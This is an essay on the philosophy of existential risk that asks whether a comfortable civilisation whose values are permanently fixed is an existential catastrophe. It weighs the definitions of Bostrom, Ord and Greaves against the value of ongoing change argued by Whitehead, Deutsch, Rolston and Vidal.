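# Is the Permanent End of Open-Ended Change an Existential Catastrophe?

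## What open-ended change, lock-in and existential catastrophe mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that brings humanity's future to an early end or destroys most of its value. Extinction is the standard example. Philosophers who write on the subject usually add a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, because it would ruin the future even though people would survive. A harder case is a civilisation that survives and lives well but stops changing.

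Suppose a world has no war, poverty or oppression. Its people are healthy and have plenty of everything, and no plague or asteroid threatens them. Their values and institutions will never change again. A child born there a million years from now will learn the same morals and live under the same laws as a child born today. Call this the fixed world. Some people feel that something terrible has happened to it, and others would gladly live there. They disagree partly about what is good and partly about words, because "the end of change" can mean several different things.

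### Four things that could end

Novelty could end, so that no new works, discoveries or forms of life appear. Diversity, the range of ways of life that exist at one time, could also end. Values could stop changing, so that each generation cares about the same things as the last. And a society could become unable to change its arrangements, even if its members later wanted to.

The description of the fixed world stipulates that values no longer change, but it leaves much else open. The inhabitants may or may not still write new music or prove new theorems. They could live in a thousand towns, each with its own fixed creed, or in one uniform town. Their institutions will not change, but it is unclear whether change is still possible.

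Some of the four can occur without the others. For example, a world government could have a liberal constitution that nobody can amend. Elections, courts and free speech would stay as they are for good, but composers could go on writing new music. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, claims that AI could help the constitution of a global government last for an extremely long time.

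The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was gloomier about a milder version of this. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have we reached the end of history?*, suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Café Américain's *Was Fukuyama Right* quotes the essay's closing prediction that there would then be neither art nor philosophy, only the care of a museum. If he was right, the end of political change would in practice also end change in art and philosophy. But this is a causal claim, and it already treats political development and art as different things. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in economics in 1848. The encyclopedia article *Stationary State* reproduces his sentence that a stationary condition of capital and population "implies no stationary state of human improvement".

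If everyone in a society held the same beliefs and changed them together every thirty years, its values would never settle, but nobody would ever meet a person who lived differently. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the real world has moved some way in this direction. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* sets out his account, in which hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures shrank to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture, while cultural change sped up. Some evidence points the other way. According to *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, differences in values between countries grew from the 1980s to 2020, and people around the world now agree less than they did about the morality of suicide or the importance of teaching children perseverance. Both accounts could be true, because the number of cultures can fall while countries' values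 grow further apart.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also treats uniform values and frozen values as separate risks, using a mathematical model of people who use AI systems and influence one another. In "normative mode collapse", values converge on a consensus that is worse than it could be for most or all of the groups involved. In value lock-in, values stop changing.

Humanity can also remain diverse after losing the ability to change course. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a paper on whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, gives the example of many independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently impossible. The settlements might differ from one another and keep changing, but humanity as a whole could never again decide anything together.

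### Lock-in

The shortest definitions of lock-in concern whether change is still possible. The *Value lock-in* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". The philosopher Toby Ord similarly writes of key features of a civilisation that are almost impossible to change.

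Finnveden and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires deciding whose abilities count. If the citizens of the fixed world could repeal any law by a simple vote, but their ancestors had designed them never to want to, they would be able to change their laws in one sense but not in another. A definition that depends on whether they are able to will be hard to use.

Their own definition is about prediction. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

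- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

Suppose five forms of world government each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run. The great powers then sign a treaty that raises the chance of one form to 96% and leaves the others with 1% each. This locks in the form of government, even if a later generation keeps the legal right to revoke the treaty. Finnveden and colleagues use "probability" to mean the forecast of a hyper-informed observer, not the hunches of the people who sign. The observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but still has to treat things like the weather as random.

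Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. A change that everyone would welcome can also be one, because neither of the two conditions requires the outcome to be bad.

Global value lock-in is the special case of lock-in that matters most for the fixed world. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition concerns only those with power, so everyone else's private opinions could still vary without limit. The smaller range can also contain more than one set of values, so rival parties within it could alternate in power forever. The fixed world is therefore an extreme case, with no movement even within the range that remains.

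Finnveden and colleagues also count a lock-in that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is. One example is a lock-in that ends when our descendants meet an alien civilisation after a billion years.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a *belief*, and treats a loss of diversity within the group as its observable sign. The paper models a group of N agents in which humans and AI systems try to estimate some quantity and defer to each other with degrees of trust λ₁ and λ₂. The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above or below 1. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. Measuring lock-in by lost diversity conflates two of the four losses, because a group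 also loses diversity when it converges on a true belief that it would drop if new evidence came in.

The broader definition also has a gap, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It does not distinguish a society that rashly froze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. The two could look exactly alike from outside.

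MacAskill thinks that no definition of lock-in will be precise. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he first considers defining it as a state that a society cannot escape. This leaves out rulers who could change their views and reshape society but never will, which he regards as some of the central cases. He then tries defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists. A loose test for persistence includes things that nobody would call lock-in. A strict one excludes a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust, which keeps changing but never becomes anything new. It also misses turning points. Whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI might shape the whole future, he argues, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

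MacAskill considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but notes that it depends on the words "notable" and "significantly". In the treaty example, a jump from 20% to 96% clearly counts, but a jump to 60% may or may not. He prefers the term persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of a civilisation's life, and that predictably alter how good its future should be. These effects come in degrees, so a real society could resemble the fixed world a little or a lot.

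### Open-ended change

Open-ended change keeps producing new forms, ideas or values without settling into a final state or a repeating cycle. The boom-and-bust society is always changing, but its change is not open-ended because it repeats the same cycle. The concept of open-ended change draws heavily on artificial life, a field where researchers study living processes by imitating them in software, hardware and chemistry.

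*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that the philosopher Mark Bedau found the phrase "open-ended evolution" in work by Kristian Lindgren from 1991 and Thomas Ray from 1996. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) dates the concern itself to the first experiments with digital evolution in the 1950s. Ray had built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and live off processor time and memory. According to *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, he was willing to call a system alive if it could replicate itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. Tierra did not meet the second condition, because it produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out, as *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* recounts. Life on Earth, by contrast, has apparently kept generating new forms for about four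 billion years.

Loosely, an open-ended evolutionary system continually produces novel organisms and does not settle into a state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Some definitions require organisms to grow more complex, while others require only new adaptations. Soros and colleagues describe a proposal by Emily Dolson and colleagues that instead lists signs that a system is *not* open-ended, including a population that does not change, a lack of novelty and a lack of ecological diversity. So biologists and programmers also found that several things can stop, and not necessarily together.

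Researchers in open-ended evolution also found that novelty can be worthless. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) discuss a very simple system by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new entities, all different but statistically much the same. The field's working categories therefore refer to "interesting" new kinds of things, though Packard and colleagues admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. Societies face the same difficulty. If the fixed world adopted a new anthem every morning by shuffling the notes of the old one, it would have novelty of a sort, but this would reassure hardly anyone worried about the end of change.

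### Measuring the loss

Whether the fixed world is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value is lost, which is usually measured by expected value. The expected value of the future is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On the scale used here, zero is the value of what remains if humanity dies out painlessly today. If there is a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 20, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. An event that cuts the chance of the better future to 10% lowers the expected value to 28, a loss of just over half.

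*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) uses premature extinction as the benchmark. The word "premature" matters because humanity will eventually end anyway for physical reasons. Greaves deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague, so the threshold could be 50% or 90%. The event in the example would be an existential catastrophe only under the 50% threshold.

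This arithmetic assumes that a future is worth 100 or 20 without explaining why. Something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about. A vaccine is valuable because it prevents illness, while health or happiness is plausibly good in itself. Change might have either or both kinds of value. In a fixed world whose values happen to be correct, someone who thinks change has final value would still have reason to regret its absence, while someone who values change only as a means of correcting moral mistakes would not.

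### Three positions

On one view, ongoing change is good in itself, so the fixed world has lost something important however good its morals are. It has mainly lost novelty, and some who hold this view think it has also lost diversity.

On a second view, permanently fixing values is dangerous because present values may be wrong, and no one could ever discover or correct the error. The worry concerns both the end of change in values and the loss of the ability to change course.

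The last view is that some things, such as basic rights, should be permanent. This view also concerns the ability to change course, but its supporters would deliberately give up part of that ability. They can still want art, ways of life and most values to keep changing.

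## Whether a comfortable but permanently fixed world fits the definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, and his 2012 definition is still the usual one. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) both adopt this wording. The fixed world is permanent by stipulation and its people do not die out early, so it fits the definition only if fixing it has drastically destroyed humanity's potential for *desirable* development.

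### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential risks by how they relate to technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious minds on computers. His four classes are:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
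- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

Bostrom uses "stagnation" to mean that humanity never reaches technological maturity, which has little to do with whether things keep changing. A civilisation that stopped changing after reaching maturity would not be stagnant in this sense. One form of stagnation is recurrent collapse, in which civilisations rise and fall for as long as there are people. A society that kept inventing new religions and new kinds of music for a million years, but with eighteenth-century tools, would also be stagnant.

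It matters when the fixed world stopped changing. If it stopped at roughly today's technology, it is a case of what Bostrom calls plateauing, however comfortable its inhabitants are. He imagines a stable global regime that blocks further technology, perhaps using ubiquitous surveillance and mind-altering drugs.

If the fixed world stopped after technological maturity, it could still be a flawed realisation, which must be both "irremediably" and "dismally" flawed. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" means that the world realises only a small part of the value it could have had. One of Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but "some other crucial ingredient" missing. He does not name the ingredient. Someone who values change for its own sake could say that it is change, but others may think that nothing is missing.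 The same disagreement would arise over subsequent ruination if a mature civilisation flourished for a while before fixing its values.

One remark in Bostrom's paper seems to count more directly against the fixed world. He defines humanity as intelligent life from Earth, not as *Homo sapiens*, because our descendants might become another species without this being a catastrophe. He adds that permanently preventing any such transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

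His reason is that the transformation could be very desirable, depending on what we became. The loss would be the better lives that our descendants might have led, and he does not claim that staying the same is bad in itself. He is also concerned with the *possibility* of transformation, and he explains in a note that a mature civilisation need not use all its technologies, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. The inhabitants of the fixed world might be able to remake their biology but never want to, in which case it is unclear whether they have lost any possibility.

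### Stagnation as a loss comparable to extinction

Bostrom lists a pleasant plateau alongside extinction because of how much future life it would rule out. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, or 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans living throughout the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life. A civilisation that never leaves Earth would have one part in 10¹⁶ of that.

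The argument is hardly weaker if humanity is unlikely to spread through the universe. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the expected future contains 10²⁸ years of life, and the Earth-bound civilisation would have one ten-billionth as many. Stagnation is better than extinction, but by this estimate the difference between them is tiny compared with what is lost in either case.

Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him on a civilisation that permanently gives up further technological progress. He compares it to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the decision may have determined the rest of its life.

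The calculation depends on adding up the value of lives. Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, whenever they occur. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an alternative in which total value is bounded. If vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, the value of an outcome is f(Σvᵢ), where f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, a billion good years on Earth might come close to it, and the rest of the universe would add little.

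Common sense seems to favor some such limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and doubts that any better future could justify trading it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Someone who simply adds up lives would have to accept the gamble if the better future were more than a thousand times as good.

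Even if the additive view is right, the argument is an objection to being small. On that view, a fixed world that spread to billions of galaxies, with the same morals and laws on every planet, would lose nothing, while an endlessly inventive civilisation that stayed on Earth would lose nearly everything. The argument counts against the fixed world only if its fixity keeps it small or keeps its people less happy than they could be.

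### What "potential" means

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord says that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Convergence Analysis quotes his examples of dystopias that people might want, such as a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion or one that never recognises some serious injustice. Ord also writes that if our potential is far greater than what we have now, merely locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe.

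He deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines three ways of filling the gap.

Potential might be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Because the regime could still be overthrown, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, and potential in this sense has not fallen. Yet the takeover is the sort of event that "existential catastrophe" was meant to cover. Greaves adds that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity.

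Potential might instead be defined as how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best available course of action. Greaves rejects this definition too. People worry about permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to follow the best course, so a definition based on that course leaves such scenarios out. It would also leave out a fixed world whose citizens could repeal a bad law tomorrow but never will.

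The remaining option is to treat potential as expected value, so that an event destroys potential when it shifts a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the example of a similar dictatorship to argue for this in 2015. They pointed out that Bostrom's definition gives an odd result if humanity escapes, because the takeover then doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, since the loss of potential wasn't permanent. On their definition, the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, and the escape is a separate "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future.

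### Greaves's test

Greaves states the expected-value definition as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future before an event, E(C) its expected value given the event C, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is the "large fraction" that she leaves vague. Her preferred version also requires the loss to be permanent, which is no obstacle for the fixed world.

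Greaves uses a case called *Secret Lock-in* to show a difficulty with the phrase "given the event". A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance that they hope will overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has already made the regime permanent. Suppose the citizens later find out.

An example with numbers that are not hers shows the problem. The citizens think they have an 80% chance of winning back a future worth 60 and a 20% chance of being stuck with one worth 2. The expected value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 2 = 48.4. Then they find proof that the regime is permanent. If they update on the proof in the ordinary way (conditioning), the expected value falls to 2. The discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the test, although it changed only what people knew.

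Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over. She therefore replaces conditioning with counterfactual imaging, a method based on what the discovery would *cause*. Finding proof does not make the regime more permanent, so the chance of lock-in stays at 20% and expected value at 48.4. She admits that someone could reasonably accept the other verdict, since it would not obviously lead anyone to spend resources badly.

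If the fixed world is a catastrophe, the catastrophe happened when its values became fixed, even if nobody noticed until later. It also has to be judged using the probabilities from before that time. People born later already know that their values will never change, so they would find no loss if they used their own probabilities. Greaves discusses the same problem for a dictatorship that everyone has known about for years, and suggests asking whether it was a catastrophe relative to what people knew beforehand.

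### Applying the test to the fixed world

Suppose again that the future has an expected value of 60 and extinction is worth 0, and let α be 0.8. An event then qualifies only if it lowers the expected value by more than 0.8 × 60 = 48.

If the future we could otherwise expect is worth 60, someone who thinks the fixed world is nearly as good might value it at 50. The loss of 10 is too small to make the fixed world an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks most of the future's value comes from ongoing change might value the same world at 8, and a loss of 52 is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

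A dictatorship worth 2, with a 1% chance of regaining a future worth 60, has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6. That is a loss of about 57.4, so the dictatorship still counts as an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of recovery. The table also shows the results for α = 0.5 and α = 0.9.

| Event | Loss | α = 0.5 (loss above 30) | α = 0.8 (loss above 48) | α = 0.9 (loss above 54) |
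|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed world valued at 50 | 10 | No | No | No |
| Fixed world valued at 8 | 52 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 57.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Forethought's *Better Futures* uses gambles to give meaning to numbers like 8 and 50, which can otherwise look arbitrary. The best achievable future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the best one and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. We can rearrange Greaves's inequality in the same way. With α at 0.8, the fixed world is an existential catastrophe only if getting it for certain is worse than a gamble with a 20% chance of keeping our present prospects and an 80% chance of painless extinction. Many people who would hate to live in the fixed world would not judge it worse than that gamble. Forethought notes that hoping for a gamble is different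 from choosing it, since it may be very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

Theories of wellbeing can easily produce gaps as large as the one between 8 and 50. Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This future could be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but it may have lost almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty matter too.

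It is unclear how many real lock-ins would fall between the extremes. *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post, criticises the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A reader commenting on the post guesses that most lock-ins that take humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which makes the post's case at greater length, suggests that even a permanent dictatorship could be anywhere from extremely bad to extremely good, depending on what the dictator wanted. If so, a fixed world worth 50 would be no more surprising than one worth 8.

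People who agree about values can still disagree about how to classify the fixed world if they make different forecasts. Suppose a pessimist thinks the future has an expected value of only 20. A fixed world worth 50 would then be a gain of 30, which is more than the expected value of the future. Under Greaves's definitions, it would be an existential eucatastrophe.

The answer also depends on whether we compare the fixed world with the expected value of the future or with the best future we could have had. Suppose the expected value of 60 comes from a 6% chance of a future worth 1,000, with nothing of value otherwise. A fixed world worth 50 loses only 10 in expectation, but it gives up 95% of the value of the best outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition uses the most optimistic comparison, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. Greaves's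 test avoids this, but we can't apply it without estimating the value of the fixed world, which depends on how much ongoing change is worth.

### Whether the definitions take sides

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, consider the reliance on value a serious fault. They argue that the field's main definitions grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that there is value in becoming posthuman, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They point out that Bostrom's classification puts a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress in the same list as extinction in a nuclear war, and they expect many people to find this unintuitive.

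The fixed world could easily be that humanity. Cremer and Kemp have no survey evidence about this comparison, but they do cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the one they criticise. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be right. Bostrom also makes fewer moral claims than their criticism might suggest. He says that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, and that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. A person could therefore agree that the billion quiet years count as permanent stagnation and still be glad to have them, which makes the label much less useful as a warning.

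Ord's definition does not mention technological maturity, but Cremer and Kemp argue that it is circular. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before holding a long reflection, a period of collective debate about what our potential is. They object that we cannot tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. They also offer a reply on his behalf, that some futures, such as a nuclear winter, are bad on almost anyone's view, so we can avoid those while we reflect. This reply seems right, but it does not settle whether the fixed world is a catastrophe, because some people would choose that world.

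They propose studying the risk of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions. "Extinction ethics" would cover how bad extinction is, and "existential ethics" would cover what is good or bad about different forms of society. The fixed world belongs to existential ethics, where people would have to argue openly for their values.

Another possible reply is to define existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, with no mention of value. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that this might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language, and people with different values might agree more easily on which events count.

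Greaves does not think that either a descriptive or an evaluative definition is clearly better. If the definition is descriptive, people can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but will disagree about how bad they are. If it is evaluative, they can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but will disagree about which events qualify. Values also shape a descriptive definition, even one that contains no value words, because whoever writes it will pick the features they believe matter most.

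*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a partly descriptive definition of existential catastrophe. It includes three outcomes, without ranking them on a common scale of severity: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it. The fixed world involves neither extinction nor collapse. If its inhabitants could not change their institutions even if they all wanted to, they might well count as disempowered. They probably would not count as disempowered if they could change any law by a simple vote but never wished to, regardless of how valuable their way of life is.

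## The view that ongoing change is good in itself

Someone who values the fixed world at 8, compared with an expected 60, must think it lacks something of very great value. This could be ongoing change, valued for its own sake.

The writers who come closest to this view were mostly working on other subjects, such as metaphysics, endangered species and the growth of knowledge. They do not all reach the same conclusion, and some may not hold the view.

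### Whether a perfect society can stay as it is

Alfred North Whitehead thought the world was made of events, not lasting things. In *Process and Reality* (1929), he calls the basic units "actual occasions", which are momentary drops of experience. Each occasion takes in the many things that already exist and combines them into one new thing, which later occasions take in too. He calls the principle behind this "creativity" and gives it the place in his system that Aristotle gave to substance.

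In Whitehead's system every occasion is new, even the most trivial event in empty space. The fixed world is therefore consistent with the nature of reality, since its people would still create novelty through ordinary acts such as eating breakfast. No society can lose creativity in this sense, so we need some other reason to mind when a society's values and institutions stop changing.

Whitehead's *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) supplies one. He claims there that "no static maintenance of perfection is possible", and that people can only choose between advance and decadence. He rests this on three principles:

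- **Process:** whatever is real is always coming into being and perishing, so nothing simply stays as it is.
- **Finiteness:** every achievement excludes others. Some ideals cannot exist together, so no single perfection contains all the rest.
- **Individuality:** a harmony is strong only if its parts matter in their own right. The statues at Chartres each have their own beauty while also serving the cathedral.

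Whitehead then describes how a civilisation goes stale. After it reaches a certain type of perfection, people keep that perfection fresh for a while by trying variations, as medieval builders did with Gothic decoration. When the variations run out, a quick and often painful transition follows if people can imagine a new type of perfection. If they can't, they repeat the old type with less and less feeling. Whitehead thought this had happened to the Greeks after their classical period, and to the Byzantine and Chinese empires for about a thousand years each. Such a society can survive for a very long time while "the values of life are slowly ebbing", and its members may not feel any pain or notice the loss.

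This nearly describes the fixed world, and it explains how a comfortable place could lose most of its value without anyone suffering. But the history is weak, because people in imperial China invented gunpowder and movable type, which we would not expect of a civilisation that only repeated itself.

A defender of the fixed world could also reply that every child hears the old songs for the first time. Whitehead thinks that later generations inherit a learned taste along with the art, and that this taste replaces the original excitement. That may be true of human psychology, but a civilisation that controlled its own biology could presumably make each child as keen as the first Athenians were.

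Whitehead thinks a stale society loses intensity of feeling. According to Victor Lowe's *Whitehead's Metaphysical System*, he found intrinsic value in every occasion of experience, however trivial. If value lies in experiences, change matters because experience goes dull without it. That would make change indispensable without making it good in itself. Whitehead sometimes seems to go further. He ranks an imperfect thing that aims at a high ideal above the perfect achievement of a lower one, which is hard to explain if only results count. But people also feel the aiming, so its value may lie in experience too.

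In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, James Burton of Goldsmiths, University of London, applies Whitehead's ideas to human extinction and similar disasters. He does not argue that change has final value. He argues that a catastrophe is the outcome of a long process with many parts, and that Bostrom's categories encourage people to think of it as a single event that either happens or does not. For example, Bostrom lists the thinning of the ozone layer as a disaster that humanity could endure, but Burton points out that we can say this only because governments acted in time.

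His approach may suit the fixed world better than an asteroid impact. On Greaves's test, the expected value of the future drops when values become fixed. But if Whitehead is right, most of the actual loss occurs over the following thousands of years, and life there doesn't stop being good on any particular day.

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks that unchanging societies are in danger, though not from boredom. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls a society static if its ways change too slowly for its members to notice. People are naturally creative, so a society can only remain static if something keeps them from developing new ideas. Deutsch thinks taboos and habits of obedience do this by disabling people's ability to criticise what they have inherited. In a dynamic society, ideas last because they survive criticism. He also argues that knowledge can grow without limit,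 and that problems are soluble but inevitable. A static society will therefore eventually face a new disease or a change in climate that it doesn't know how to deal with.

Most of these arguments give change only instrumental value. New knowledge is good because it solves problems, and suppressing ideas is bad because of what it does to people. The fixed world, as described, has neither plague nor oppression, so neither argument applies directly.

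Deutsch would probably reject the description of the fixed world. If its inhabitants are creative, one of them will eventually think of a better law, and the world will stay fixed only if something stops the others from adopting it. If they are not creative, they have lost an ability that he regards as central to being a person. A defender of the fixed world could reply that its people already have the best possible laws and know it. Deutsch denies that anyone could be in that position, because he thinks every solution brings new problems. He therefore never has to decide whether the growth of knowledge would still be good if there were nothing left to improve, so we can't tell whether he values it for its own sake.

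### From species to speciation

Environmental ethics supports the value of change more directly. Rolston (1985), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, argues that people have duties to species as well as to individual animals and plants. He thinks species are more like mountains and rivers than lines of latitude, because biologists discover them rather than invent them, even though their edges can be fuzzy and they change over evolutionary time.

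Rolston calls extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it destroys a process that generates life, as well as the individuals alive at the time. If a hunter kills one tiger, other tigers carry on the line, but the death of the last tiger ends the line and prevents everything that might have descended from it.

Rolston counts the formation of new species among the wonders of the earth, and holds that to value it directly is to value the evolutionary process. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

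1. Species have value apart from their use to people.
2. A species is not a fixed pattern. It is a line of descent that came from earlier species and may give rise to later ones.
3. To value a species is therefore already to value a stretch of the evolutionary process.
4. So the process has value in itself, and not only because of the species it has produced.

He adds the practical point that nobody can preserve the process without preserving its products, so endangered species are a convenient marker for what we ought to protect.

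We can generally value a product without valuing what made it. Someone can love pearls, for example, without admiring the irritation of oysters. The second step is meant to block this comparison, because a species, unlike a pearl, never separates from the process that made it, just as a dance exists only while people are dancing.

But a line of descent can continue without producing anything very new. Horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for hundreds of millions of years. Valuing them means valuing birth, survival and reproduction, all of which the fixed world has in plenty. So the argument supports the value of life continuing, but not the value of open-ended change.

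Rolston's argument supports open-ended change only if people share his attitude to speciation itself. Imagine that keepers could maintain every existing species in large, comfortable reserves forever, while discreetly preventing any lasting genetic change, so that no new species ever appeared. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong. They might be objecting to the keepers' interference, so we could imagine instead that genetic change stopped by itself. They might also regret the loss of the species that would have evolved, but that is again a concern about the products of change rather than the process. Any unease that remains after setting aside both concerns would support Rolston, but there may not be much of it.

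The comparison with extinction also works only in part. In the fixed world, as after an extinction, nothing new will ever branch off from what exists, but no line of descent ends and nobody dies early.

### Continuing evolution as the ultimate good

Clément Vidal, a philosopher who writes on the far future of the cosmos, states outright what the others only suggest. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal (2013) concludes that "the ultimate good is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process". He starts from evolutionary ethics, which he says treats survival as the most important value. This leaves open what should survive and for how long. It could be a person, a family, a culture or a planet, for a century or for billions of years. Vidal chooses the broadest answer to both questions and concludes that the evolutionary process should continue forever.

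Vidal means this literally. He expects the universe to run down, so he wants intelligent life to learn to make new universes that will themselves evolve and reproduce. Humanity has no special place in his plan. About 99.9% of all species that ever existed have gone extinct, and he sees no reason to expect ours to be an exception.

He even objects to people living forever, and compares an immortal human to a plant that decided to stop animals from emerging. The fixed world would block new forms of life in much the same way, on a larger scale. If he is right, it could be worse than human extinction, provided that something else survived us and kept evolving. Most writers on existential risk would consider human extinction worse.

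An obvious objection is that we can't derive what ought to happen from what does happen. Evolution has gone on for billions of years, but it may not be good that it continues. Vidal replies that everyone makes this kind of inference, and that the issue is how to make it well. He contrasts two examples. Herbert Spencer argued against laws to protect the poor on the ground that nature weeds out the weak, and we rightly reject this. But nobody objects to the argument that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it.

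The second inference looks harmless only because we all accept an unstated premise, that it is good for humans to get what they need. The corresponding premise in Vidal's own case would be that it is good for evolution to continue, which is what he is trying to establish.

Vidal also appeals to psychology. The psychologist Robert Kegan described how people mature by gaining distance from what used to define them, as when a child once ruled by its impulses learns to control them. Vidal adds three further stages, in which people identify with evolution on Earth, then with the universe, and finally with an endless series of universes. He admits that no psychological research supports these additions. Without such research, the scheme mostly restates his ethics, since he made his own view the top stage.

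### Which changes count

A society could change constantly by inventing a new form of cruelty every century. This case is awkward for the view that change is good in itself, and those who hold the view are well aware of it. Whitehead, in a passage that Burton quotes, remarks that a novelty "may be good or bad".

Each of them therefore adds a condition. In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead wants change that keeps a background of order. If the past dominates, life becomes repetition, and if people lose the past altogether, new things have nothing to stand out against. Whitehead also thought that even welcome change involves loss, so he would not say that faster change is always better. He describes the fading of the past as the deepest evil in the world, and hopes for an order in which novelty doesn't involve loss.

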